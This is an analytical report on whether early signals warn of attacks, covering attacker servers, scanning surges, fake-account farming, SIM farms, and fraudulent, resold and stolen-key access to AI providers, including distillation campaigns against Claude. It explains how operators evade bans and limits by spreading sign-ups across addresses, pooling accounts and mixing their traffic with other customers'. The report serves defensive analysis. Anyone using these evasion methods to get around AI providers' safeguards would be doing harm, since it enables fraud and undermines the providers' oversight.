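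Atropos found about three times as many attacker addresses as the reports had published. To test its accuracy, the team asked an analyst from another organisation, with over 20 years' experience, to label a separate set of records. Atropos's labels matched the analyst's on 91% of the records, but the analyst accepted only about three quarters of the addresses Atropos attributed to attackers. More than a third of the addresses the analyst rejected belonged to Cloudflare, a content network whose addresses many sites share, or to the hosting company Namecheap. The analyst did not count shared addresses as the attackers' own.

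The groups had attached these addresses to their domains an average of 317 days, and a median of 187 days, before the first public report. By the day of the report, 73.6% of the addresses were no longer in use by those domains. The median address had gone out of use 75 days before the report.

It is tempting to read the 317 days as time in which a defender could have stopped the attack. But the figure is a sum:

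days from address to report = preparation + attack before discovery + investigation and publication

Only the part of the interval before the first attack can give the first victim any warning. Suppose a group attaches an address on 1 January, breaks into its first victim on 1 February, and appears in a public report on 14 November. The interval is 317 days, but a perfect detector could have given the first victim only 31 days' warning. If the break-in had come on 2 January, the interval would be the same but the warning would be one day. Avgetidis and colleagues recorded the start and end of the interval but not the date of the first attack, so their data don't show how much of it came before the attack. They also describe the figure as an upper estimate of how long the groups stayed hidden, because it includes the time needed to write a report.

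Atropos also can't identify infrastructure while an attacker is still preparing, because it needs domains that somebody has already reported and the date of the report. That date also influences which addresses the classifier accepts as hostile, so the measured intervals depend partly on what the analysts who labelled its training data considered plausible. The data offers limited help in predicting a group's next server from its last one, because on average a group reused only 26% of its hosting networks from one year to another.

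The addresses in a report are much more useful for checking past contact than for blocking attacks, because the group has already left most of those servers by publication day. An organisation that has kept its own network logs can check whether any of its machines contacted the servers while they were active. Avgetidis and colleagues calculate that it would need 19 to 25 months of logs to cover 90% of the servers.

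### A vendor's 104 days

Security vendors advertise similar lead times. Silent Push, which tracks attackers' servers through DNS, registration, certificate and configuration data, claims an average of 104 days. Silent Push's *Case Study* explains the measurement. One customer, a large media company, sent Silent Push suspicious domains and addresses from its alert system, and the two companies compared the date of the first alert for each domain or address with the date Silent Push had first detected it. The median lead time was 117 days, and seven published examples range from 16 to 305 days.

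This lead time is better defined than most advertised ones, but it ends at the first alert at one customer. By then the attacker may have used the same server against other companies for months. The average also covers only items that appeared in both the customer's alerts and Silent Push's data. If Silent Push had listed 10,000 servers as hostile and 50 later appeared in the alerts, the average lead for those 50 could be 104 days whether or not the other 9,950 were hostile. Silent Push does not give the number of items behind its average, the share of hostile items it missed, or a false-positive rate.

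Silent Push's own descriptions of the figure also vary. *What Is the Preparation Phase?* describes it once as 104 days ahead of a conventional alert and once as 104 days before the indicators "appear elsewhere". *What Does 104 Days of Lead Time Actually Mean for Your SOC?* gives the lead as often more than 100 days before attackers weaponise the servers, an interval the case study did not measure. *Preemptive Cyber Defense* now advertises 157 days before a campaign reaches the customer and does not explain the method.

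### Surges in scanning

Some defenders try to forecast attacks from scanning, in which attackers probe large numbers of addresses to find which ones run a particular product. The security company GreyNoise (2025), which operates sensors that receive these probes, reported that surges in scanning often come shortly before the disclosure of a new software flaw.

The study covered 216 surges from September 2024 onwards. The targets were "edge" products such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. In 80% of cases, a new entry for the same technology appeared in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, within six weeks, and in half of them within three.

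These percentages mean little without knowing how often the vendors normally disclose flaws. If a vendor disclosed one every four weeks on average, at random times, there would be a 78% chance of a disclosure in the six weeks after any given day, and a 53% chance in the first three. The choice of products also favored the result, since GreyNoise found the pattern only for certain products from eight vendors. Bob Rudis, its head of data science, said in The CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025) that his team had dropped products under constant attack, where no surge stood out. He also said that fewer than 30 disclosed flaws lay behind the roughly 200 surges, so the surges were far from independent evidence. He described the result only as a correlation.

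A follow-up study by GreyNoise (2026) was stronger because it compared the results with chance. It covered 103 days, 18 vendors and 104 surges, and 68 of the surges came before a disclosure by the same vendor. According to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*, about half of the surges came within three weeks of a disclosure, 36% more than chance would produce. About 37 in every 100 surges would therefore fall that close to a disclosure by chance, which leaves a real but modest gain of about 13, well short of the 80% headline figure from the year before.

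SC Media and Cybersecurity Dive also give results by type of activity:

| Main activity in the surge | Surges | Followed by a disclosure | Average lead over disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 42 | 57% | 12.1 days |
| Guessing passwords | 18 | 56% | 7.8 days |
| Trying to run code on the device | 12 | 42% | 9.0 days |

The last group is so small that 42% means five surges, so its lower rate may be an accident.

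The best case in the study involves a critical flaw in Cisco's network equipment, disclosed on 25 February 2026. GreyNoise had recorded eight surges against Cisco products before then, the earliest 39 days before disclosure. In the last 18 days before disclosure, connections rose while the number of addresses behind them fell by 81% to 95%. GreyNoise interprets this as a shift from broad searching to a few operators concentrating on chosen targets. For a serious flaw in Fortinet's products, a surge gave only one day of warning.

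GreyNoise measured the lead time from the surge in scanning to the flaw's disclosure, and the median was 11 days. It also cites the security company Mandiant's finding that attackers now begin exploiting flaws an average of seven days before disclosure, so some of the 11 days may fall after the first victims. A match requires only that the surge and the flaw involve the same vendor, so the scanners may have been after something else.

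GreyNoise sells data on such surges, and its public statements about them differ in confidence. Its founder, Andrew Morris, said "This is like clockwork now" in CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability*. GreyNoise's report calls the patterns "hypotheses worth investigating, not ... validated detection logic", which fits the numbers better. Even so, a company that sees a surge against its firewall can turn on extra logging and get a patching team ready, and loses little if nothing follows.

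### Forecasting who will be attacked

A surge against a product doesn't show which organisations will be victims. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast that in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), using only what outsiders could measure. They collected 258 features of each organisation's network. Some were signs of poor management, such as misconfigured DNS servers. Others tracked spam, phishing and scanning from the organisation's own addresses, which suggests that somebody has already taken over machines there. They trained a classifier on these features and tested it against more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. It detected 90% of the organisations that had an incident, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

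Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 organisations have a reported breach in a given period. The classifier would flag 9 of them, along with 99 others, so 8% of its flags would be correct. That would make it a poor alarm for a security team but very useful to an insurer, because a flagged organisation would be about 74 times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged one. When Karir, Liu and colleagues presented the work to network operators under the same title, they named insurers setting premiums and companies checking their suppliers among the intended users. Two of the researchers worked at QuadMetrics, a start-up that the credit-scoring company FICO bought in 2016.

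The method measures the victim's weakness and largely ignores the attacker's preparation. It can help estimate the risk of an attack, but it can't predict when one will come or who will carry it out.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, wanted to forecast cyberattacks using signals from outside the victim's network. Its *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)* explains that defenders usually detect attacks in their late phases, so observing the earlier target research and planning could give warning before the worst damage. In Federal News Network's *Forecasting cyber attacks not a rainy day goal for Intel community*, IARPA's Jason Matheny listed several such signals, including attackers' own chatter, the web searches they run while mapping a network, and the black-market prices of attack code for undisclosed flaws.

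IARPA hired several contractors, including BAE Systems on a contract worth about $11.4 million, to turn such signals into warnings. SecurityWeek's *U.S Awards Cyber Attack Prediction Program Contract to BAE Systems* quotes IARPA as defining warnings to include "probabilistic forecasts and/or detections". Detecting an attack doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. A fair test of forecasts would specify the target, type of attack and time period in advance, then count how many forecasts came true and how many attacks weren't forecast.

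By May 2018, researchers in IARPA's CAUSE programme thought they had found a way to forecast when and where attacks would arrive, according to Federal News Network (2018). IARPA does not seem to have published overall accuracy figures for the programme since then. The forecasts may have worked, but without those figures CAUSE cannot count as evidence that outside signals predict specific attacks.

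### Where the trail goes cold

Shared hosting weakens nearly all of these methods. A hosting company may put thousands of customers on one address, so the address is weak evidence about any one of them. MANTIS leaves out hijacked websites and pages on web-hosting services for this reason. When its developers included them, the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 89.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 4.55%. At a base rate of 6.3%, these changes would cut precision from 93% to 57%. Blocking a shared address also cuts off its innocent customers, which may be one reason that, in the Atropos study, only 44% of the reports that listed domains also listed addresses.

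A content network such as Cloudflare can stand between a website and its visitors to speed up the site and absorb attacks on it. This hides the server, because DNS records then show the content network's address instead. Avgetidis and colleagues found that 74 of the groups they studied had used Cloudflare for at least one domain since 2023, a sharp increase. Investigators can sometimes find an older record from before a group switched. Otherwise, they depend on the content network, which knows where it forwards the traffic, to identify the server.

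Attackers can also route their traffic through ordinary homes. Some services rent out household internet connections, so probes or logins appear to come from a home address with no record of abuse. Blocking that address may cut off the household, and the attacker can switch to another. Hijacked devices, such as home routers and cameras, cause the same problem, and because the attacker has not rented a server, no hosting company has a customer record to examine.

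Signals can become less useful once defenders start using them. Rudis said attackers used to make regular inventory scans of the internet, but these dropped sharply after companies like GreyNoise began reporting them. The most capable groups can now get much of the same information from commercial services that scan the internet for legitimate customers, without the eventual target seeing anything unusual. Server fingerprints have a similar weakness because they depend on attackers building each machine the same way, and AI agents that set up servers may make it easier to vary how they are built.

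## Bulk account creation on email and social platforms

An attacker who hides a server behind a hijacked router still needs accounts on the services the victims use. Platforms can directly observe account farming, which is the bulk opening or buying of such accounts. Unlike a registrar, a platform can also keep observing the customer afterwards.

Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, as Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Entity Classification*. Even so, about 5% of the accounts active each month were abusive. The main difficulty is telling whether a large group of accounts belongs to one person or to many. Platforms either score each sign-up alone or look for links between accounts.

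### Scoring one sign-up at a time

Platforms score sign-ups much as registries score new domain names. The platform has the user's internet address, device and software, confirmed email address or phone number, and the time they took to fill in the form. Software that opens accounts in bulk tends to get some of these details slightly wrong.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Wechat Sybil Detection*, looked for such mistakes in a day's registrations on WeChat, China's largest messaging platform. (A Sybil is one of many fake accounts that one person controls.) In 65% of the fake accounts, the phone number and the internet address came from different places, which was rare among genuine accounts. Of the roughly 2,000 accounts registered from one outdated version of Android, 96.5% were fake. Fake registrations also continued through the middle of the night, when genuine ones almost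 stopped.

No single detail is enough to identify bulk account creation. Many sign-ups from one internet address look suspicious, but a mobile operator may put thousands of customers behind the same address. On Twitter, 27% of the addresses behind legitimate accounts had registered ten or more accounts, compared with 50% of the addresses that professional account sellers used. The other half of the sellers' addresses had registered fewer than ten each, so the sellers had learned to spread their sign-ups across many addresses.

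### Buying 121,027 Twitter accounts

The Twitter figures come from Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*. With Twitter's permission, the team bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, at a median price of four cents each. The study began with accounts that no spammer had used yet, whereas most studies of fake accounts begin with those a platform has caught.

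Merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day. They had confirmed an email address for 77% of the accounts, and the largest merchant had an estimated 21,800 internet addresses available in a single day. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, 92% of the merchants' attempts failed, but they kept trying.

The merchants had held the accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them. This lead time is unusually clear because a buyer cannot misuse an account before buying it. For half of the accounts, an alarm at registration would have come at least a month before the first misuse. For merchants who created accounts to order, the lead was less than a day. Twitter made little use of this time. It suspended accounts mainly for visible misconduct such as posting spam links, and had caught only 8% of the accounts that the team bought and left idle.

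The team then built a detector from its purchases. The team worked out how each merchant's software composed names and email addresses, which optional steps it skipped after sign-up, which browsers it imitated, and how quickly it submitted the sign-up form (a second or less for one merchant). They compared these patterns with every account registered in the previous year and found several million matches.

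A manual check of a sample put precision at 99.99%. Twitter suspended the accounts, and only 0.08% of them asked for reinstatement. Staff judged 93% of those requests to be fraudulent too. Some innocent owners may not have asked because they had lost interest in their accounts, so the true precision could be somewhat lower. The 95% detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team measured it on the same purchased accounts it had used to build the patterns, and it covers only these 27 merchants.

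Right after the mass suspension, Thomas and colleagues ordered another 14,067 accounts, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later, 54% of a new order was suspended, so nearly half the accounts worked. Prices had barely changed. The team had applied its detection patterns only to past registrations and did not expect them to keep working once merchants adapted. The detector and the prices are now out of date, but the finding about idle stock still matters to anyone who waits for misconduct before acting.

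### Linking accounts to each other

A merchant can make each account look ordinary, but giving every one its own device, phone number and payment card is expensive. Platforms therefore also compare accounts with each other. Suppose a paid service receives six sign-ups:

| Account | Card | Device | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | X | 03:02 |
| B | 1 | Y | 03:04 |
| C | 2 | Y | 03:06 |
| D | 3 | Z | 03:05 |
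| E | 4 | W | 14:10 |
| F | 4 | W | 19:45 |

One rule for linking accounts gives each pair 2 points for a shared card, 2 for a shared device and 1 for opening within ten minutes of each other, and links any pair that scores at least 3. Suppose accounts A and B share a card, B and C share a device, and all three opened within ten minutes of each other. A and B score 3, as do B and C. A and C score only 1, but both are linked to B, so all three form one cluster. Account D opened in the same hour as the others but gets no link. Accounts E and F score 4 because they share a card and a device, but they could easily belong to a couple with one card and one tablet.

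No card or device in the table appears more than twice, so a rule that counted uses of each would have missed the first cluster. The couple shows why platforms usually ignore small clusters. Larger clusters can also mislead, because one shared library computer can link two groups of strangers. The density of links helps distinguish these cases, since most accounts in a real farm link to many others, while innocent users tend to link to one or two.

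WeChat has used a system called Ianus to check new accounts for fakes every day. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (2019) describes how Ianus compared pairs of new accounts for shared details and shared oddities, then looked for groups of accounts with many links between them. It flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts, and WeChat's security team found more than 96% of the flags correct.

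Ianus was trained on accounts that staff or other systems had already labelled, but the later system of Yang and colleagues needs no training labels. It adds up fixed weights for what two accounts have in common, such as 2 for the same device, 1.5 for the same Wi-Fi router, 1 for the same phone-number prefix and 0.5 if both opened between two and five in the morning. It links the accounts if the total is above 3.5. The 1.5 million daily sign-ups form more than a trillion pairs, so the system compares only accounts that share at least one detail.

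A second step is supposed to spare genuine users who ended up in a cluster by accident. It adds the weights of an account's links and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = tanh(*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … )

The system flags accounts that score above 0.75. With the published settings, a single link is enough to flag an account, because each link has a weight above 3.5 and tanh(3.5) is already 0.998. Unless the version in use rescales the weights, only the threshold for drawing a link determines which accounts are flagged.

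In one week of October 2017, about 5 million of WeChat's 10.4 million new accounts were fake. A detection system found 50% to 60% of them, with a precision of about 96%. The precision formula gives a *D*/*F* (detection rate over false-positive rate) of about 26, compared with about 200 for the domain-scoring systems in their tests. The precision is high because nearly half the sign-ups were fake. If one new account in a hundred were fake, only about one in five of the accounts flagged by the same detector would be fake.

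These figures depend on labels that Tencent, WeChat's owner, based on user reports, audits and the accounts' later behaviour. Fake accounts that lay idle could therefore be labelled genuine, which would overstate the detection rate and understate the precision. In daily use, the system caught about 400,000 accounts a day, with an estimated precision of 90% to 95%, based on appeals and spot checks. It runs at midnight on the day's registrations, so a fake account opened in the early morning has most of a day to do harm.

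### Accounts that act together

Careful merchants can avoid shared details at sign-up, but their customers still want many accounts to do the same thing by a deadline. SynchroTrap, which Facebook built to catch this, is the subject of Cao, Yang and colleagues' *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014). It counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as one internet address or one followed account, and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. For any two accounts it then computes

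similarity = matched actions / all distinct actions of the two accounts

If two accounts each upload ten photos in a week and eight of them match, their similarity is the eight shared actions divided by the twelve distinct ones, or 0.67. The system groups similar accounts and discards groups of fewer than 200, because Facebook's security team had found that almost all accounts in the larger groups were malicious.

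In August 2013 SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Specialists who checked a sample put precision above 99%. Facebook's other defences had missed 88% of the accounts. Many belonged to real people whose passwords had been stolen, so no sign-up check could have caught them. Among the accounts that installed malicious apps, 28.6% were fakes and 64.3% had been taken over through malware or trickery. Those percentages match 4 and 9 out of 14, so the sample may have been as small as 14 accounts.

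SynchroTrap can detect accounts only once they are active, so it can shorten a campaign but cannot warn of its first harmful act. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts it caught had been caught before and were back in use because whoever controlled them had passed Facebook's CAPTCHA or text-message check.

These figures are from 2013, when Facebook was much smaller. Its later system, Deep Entity Classification, describes each account by the accounts it is connected to. An attacker can choose a plausible name and age for a fake profile, but has much less control over who its friends are and how they behave. Facebook trains the model first on many rough automatic labels and then on a small number of careful human ones. According to VentureBeat (2019), simpler models still handle sign-ups, and the new system handles the difficult cases. *Deep Entity Classification* reports that the system cut abusive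 accounts by 27% beyond what the older methods achieved. The system has to wait for an account to acquire friends, so it gives less warning than a sign-up score.

### A market price as a warning

Platforms also made sign-ups more expensive by asking for a phone number. In 2013, merchants quoted $0.45 to $1.50 for a Facebook account with a verified phone number and $0.10 for one without. Demand then grew for phone numbers. Instead of buying an account, a customer can pay a vendor to receive the platform's verification text on a spare number and pass on the code.

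The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which a University of Cambridge team launched in December 2025, tracks the daily price of account verifications for more than 500 platforms in every country (University of Cambridge, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*). The cheapest verifications cost 8 cents (Min, 2025, Euronews). Thomas and colleagues saw offers of 10 to 15 cents for bulk orders in 2013, so the lowest prices have not risen.

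The index takes its prices from five vendors. According to the explanation quoted in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, the team found seventeen vendors, looked at the ten with the most web traffic, and kept those that openly published price and stock and sold verifications of comparable quality. The index does not cover private deals or in-house SIM farms.

The Cambridge researchers tested whether prices rise before elections, using 61 national votes. In the 30 days before a vote, prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, with no similar rise on platforms such as Facebook. They suggest that this is because Telegram and WhatsApp users can see a sender's phone number, so a campaign aimed at voters needs local numbers, whereas a Facebook account opened cheaply abroad can be used for an election anywhere.

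This price signal is the closest thing to a market-wide precursor of online manipulation, and no single platform could produce it. It is still far from a usable warning. An average rise over 61 elections does not show how often prices rise by 12% when no election is near, which is needed to calculate a false-positive rate. Election dates are already known, so a useful warning would have to identify the elections that somebody is about to manipulate, and the test did not check whether manipulation followed.

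A higher price can also mean that supply has fallen, for instance after a police raid. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index records stock as well as price, according to its website, but stock shrinks whether demand grows or supply falls. Sales figures would distinguish the two, because sales rise when demand grows and drop when supply falls.

### Police raids on SIM farms

The vendors rely on SIM farms, which are rooms full of devices called SIM boxes. Each box holds many SIM cards, so software can send and receive texts on thousands of numbers. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided one such network in Operation SIMCARTEL. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* quotes figures from Europol, the EU's police agency: 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 active SIM cards, five servers and seven arrests. Investigators linked the network to more than 1,700 fraud cases in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia.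 Losses in Austria alone came to about €4.5 million, and customers had used the service to open more than 49 million accounts, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*.

There were more than 1,200 accounts for every card the police seized, so either each number was used to open accounts on many services or the network kept replacing its cards. CPO Magazine describes a similar raid in New York a month earlier.

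Lithuanian police found another network that October after noticing unusually heavy use of prepaid SIM cards around certain mobile masts, according to the Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. They narrowed the source down to three sites but had trouble finding the machines inside large commercial buildings. The suspects had allegedly travelled around Europe buying cards in bulk. Mobile operators can therefore notice a SIM farm before any platform has seen the accounts, though the cards could be used for phone scams as well as fake accounts on PayPal or WhatsApp.

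### How many farmed accounts do serious harm?

The SIMCARTEL figures of 49 million accounts and 3,200 fraud cases give roughly one known case for every 15,000 accounts. Many victims never report fraud, and these cases come from only two countries, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, the ratio would be about one in 150. The rate per customer would be higher, since one fraudster may use hundreds of accounts. But a platform that treated each farmed account as a sign of coming fraud would nearly always be wrong, even if it never mistook a real person for a fake.

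Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* that fake accounts generate the vast majority of harmful actions and content on social networks. This is compatible with the ratio above because their claim does not cover how many fake accounts go on to do harm.

The rest are mostly used for petty abuse. In SynchroTrap's month of data, about 61% of detections involved accounts inflating likes on Facebook pages or followers on Instagram. Another 6% involved uploading spam photos, and 8% involved installing rogue apps, which could later send spam or steal personal information. The remaining quarter were synchronised logins, whose purpose is unclear.

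Attackers also get most of these accounts from merchants, so the sign-up patterns reflect the merchant's habits. Thomas and colleagues could tell which of the 27 merchants had made an account, but not who would buy it. Most buyers wanted to advertise pills or fake antivirus software. Others had already used fraudulent Twitter accounts to drown out political speech, and accounts bought for either purpose would have looked the same at registration.

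## Fraudulent and resold accounts at AI providers

AI companies face much the same trade in bulk accounts as Twitter did, but they can see more of what the accounts are for, because an account is useful only when somebody sends requests through it, and the provider receives every request. Providers have used these requests to uncover networks of thousands of accounts. They have learned much less about the people behind those networks, and early warning of harm depends on knowing what those people intend.

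### Why one account is rarely enough

Providers limit what each account can do. Paid plans have usage caps, each new customer gets a free trial or credit only once, and a provider that notices misuse can close the account. The number of accounts a campaign needs is therefore roughly

accounts needed = total requests / requests per account before a limit or ban

Someone who wants to send a million requests and loses each account after a thousand requests needs a thousand accounts. Splitting the work also hides it, because an ordinary developer could send a thousand requests in a week.

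Other users need an account that seems to belong to someone in another country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) notes that customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, and that Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. A reseller network gets around these restrictions by forwarding customers' requests through its own accounts. This also hides the customers, because the provider sees the reseller's IP address and payment details instead of theirs.

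Bulk accounts give no warning of misuse that does not require them. A fraudster who wants one convincing letter can get it from a single ordinary account, and someone running an open-weight model on their own machines never deals with a provider.

### Where the accounts come from

Automated sign-up is the cheapest source of accounts. Okta, whose software handles sign-ups and logins for other companies, studied the market for AI accounts in 2026. In one case, it logged more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 internet addresses at an AI video company that offered free trials. Many used throwaway email addresses, and the most common email provider was a popular Chinese one.

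Okta has published two different date ranges for this episode. The original study gives 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, while *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) puts all the attempts within one month of 2026. The shorter period is more likely, since "2023" may be a mistake for "2026" in the original dates. The difference matters for designing an alarm. Over one month, each address made about 14 attempts a day, which a simple count would catch, but over three years the rate would be about one attempt every three days, which a simple count could miss.

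Even the one-month version implies a crude operation, averaging about 420 sign-up attempts per address. Half of the addresses that the professional sellers used to register Twitter accounts had registered fewer than ten each. A farm that spread its sign-ups across thousands of household connections would not stand out in a count of sign-ups per address.

Resellers can profit from the free credits that come with new accounts. Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising cheap access to AI models, usually at 70% to 90% below the official price. One explained on its website that it collected cloud accounts with free introductory credit, pooled them, and charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price. The cloud company gave each new account $100 in credit, so a reseller charging 10% would earn about $10 per account. This is profitable if opening an account costs less than that, and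 the cheapest phone verifications cost 8 cents. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 customers, 872 of them active. Another service attributed its low prices to start-up credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

Criminals also steal access to existing accounts. Kirk, a director of Okta's research team, describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. His team examined data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained dozens of working API keys (codes that let software use an account) and thousands of unexpired session tokens (files that keep a person logged in to a website). Some criminals collect logins for AI tools by infecting software that developers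 use, then sell the logins to other groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

A stolen key is harder to spot than a fake account because it belongs to a genuine customer, whose account may be years old, so the provider has no suspicious sign-up to score. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. It also describes members of a criminal group who used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider can notice only that an existing customer has started to behave differently, and the customer may notice only when the bill arrives.

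Reseller networks draw on all of these sources. Anthropic describes networks that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and also use stolen keys until they stop working. Some also exploit their own customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, Anthropic's model, but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

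A reseller knows who its customers are and what they ask. The provider could answer many of its own questions from the reseller's records, but these are hard to get. Zhang and colleagues examined 17 resellers and found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the team published.

### Two state-linked groups

Spies also use these methods. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6201, one of two China-linked hacking groups it described, had tried to use a publicly available program that opens premium AI accounts automatically. The program reportedly handles the whole sign-up, including the CAPTCHAs and text-message checks meant to stop bots, then immediately cancels the subscription. Google's analysts see this as a way to get large-scale access to high-end models while protecting the group's work from account bans.

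The second group, UNC5673, has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used public software that combines accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single connection, letting a user draw on all of them and share the cost. If one account is closed, the others keep working.

These findings are the clearest evidence that groups which break into government networks also prepare their AI access in bulk. Google does not say how many accounts either group opened or how long before an intrusion it opened them, so the findings don't establish a lead time. The same traces can also come from people who are not spies. Many ordinary customers cancel a subscription within minutes to avoid being charged again. Similar pooling software is also common. Zhang and colleagues studied 17 resellers that they found through academic papers, and 11 of them ran on open-source programs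 that combine access to many models.

Google suggests that AI providers analyse network data associated with pooling services. This could identify UNC5673, but it could also flag many people unconnected to it.

### 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges

The best-documented account networks were used for a different purpose, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. But it takes very large numbers of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

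On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of secretly training their models on Claude's outputs, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The network also mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Those customers' accounts would have looked nearly the same as the rest, and banning the whole network would have cut them off too.

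Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to connect the accounts:

- **DeepSeek's** accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns, and some shared payment methods. The timing suggested that software was dividing one stream of work among them. Metadata attached to the requests then led Anthropic to particular researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot** used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
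- **MiniMax** was identifiable from request metadata and its servers, and the timing of the requests fitted its published product plans.

The first of these resembles how social platforms cluster fake accounts, with payment cards and timing as the links. The rest depends on mistakes that a more careful operator could avoid. Anthropic also had help from other companies that had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

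Repetition in the requests was another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would not worry a reviewer by itself. But hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all seeking the same narrow skill.

Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence. It did not publish its data or say how many accounts it had linked by mistake, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-positive rate. The company competes with the accused firms, and its announcement argues for stricter controls on chip exports to China. The details about named researchers and product plans make it unlikely that the attributions are entirely wrong, but the count of 24,000 accounts comes from Anthropic itself.

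Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, though Anthropic does not say how long before. It did not catch the campaign before the first harmful act, because the harm it objected to was the extraction itself, which was already under way. Anthropic also saw how quickly the campaign could adapt when MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

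Only the sign-ups could have given a warning before the extraction. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up offers, and it has since tightened verification for all three.

### Larger campaigns and a government advisory

By September 2026, Anthropic had found further distillation by seven laboratories based in China. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July, over nine times the February total for all three companies. Alibaba's operators used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies were using the same resellers.

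Anthropic's figures for individual campaigns show how differently the accounts behaved. The last column divides exchanges by accounts and days.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
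| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

An alert set at 200 exchanges a day would flag typical accounts in the first two campaigns but miss those in the last two. It would also flag legitimate developers who leave programming agents running all day. A typical Moonshot account made six requests a day, fewer than many office workers make, and could be identified only by its connection to the other 5,379.

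According to Anthropic, Moonshot also used fraudulent accounts to forward requests to Claude from customers who believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot then sent them Claude's answers.

The US government made similar accusations on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accuse the companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands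 to millions of queries on a single topic. When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another.

The advisory is only partly independent evidence. It covers models from several companies, which supports the claim that the campaigns went well beyond Claude. But some details, such as MiniMax's move to a new Claude model within 24 hours, match what Anthropic published in February and probably came from there. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

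The agencies advise providers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription price would suggest, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and accounts whose timing matches. All three justify a closer look, but a company that moves its whole customer service to a new AI provider would also reach its limit at once. The agencies also suggest quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

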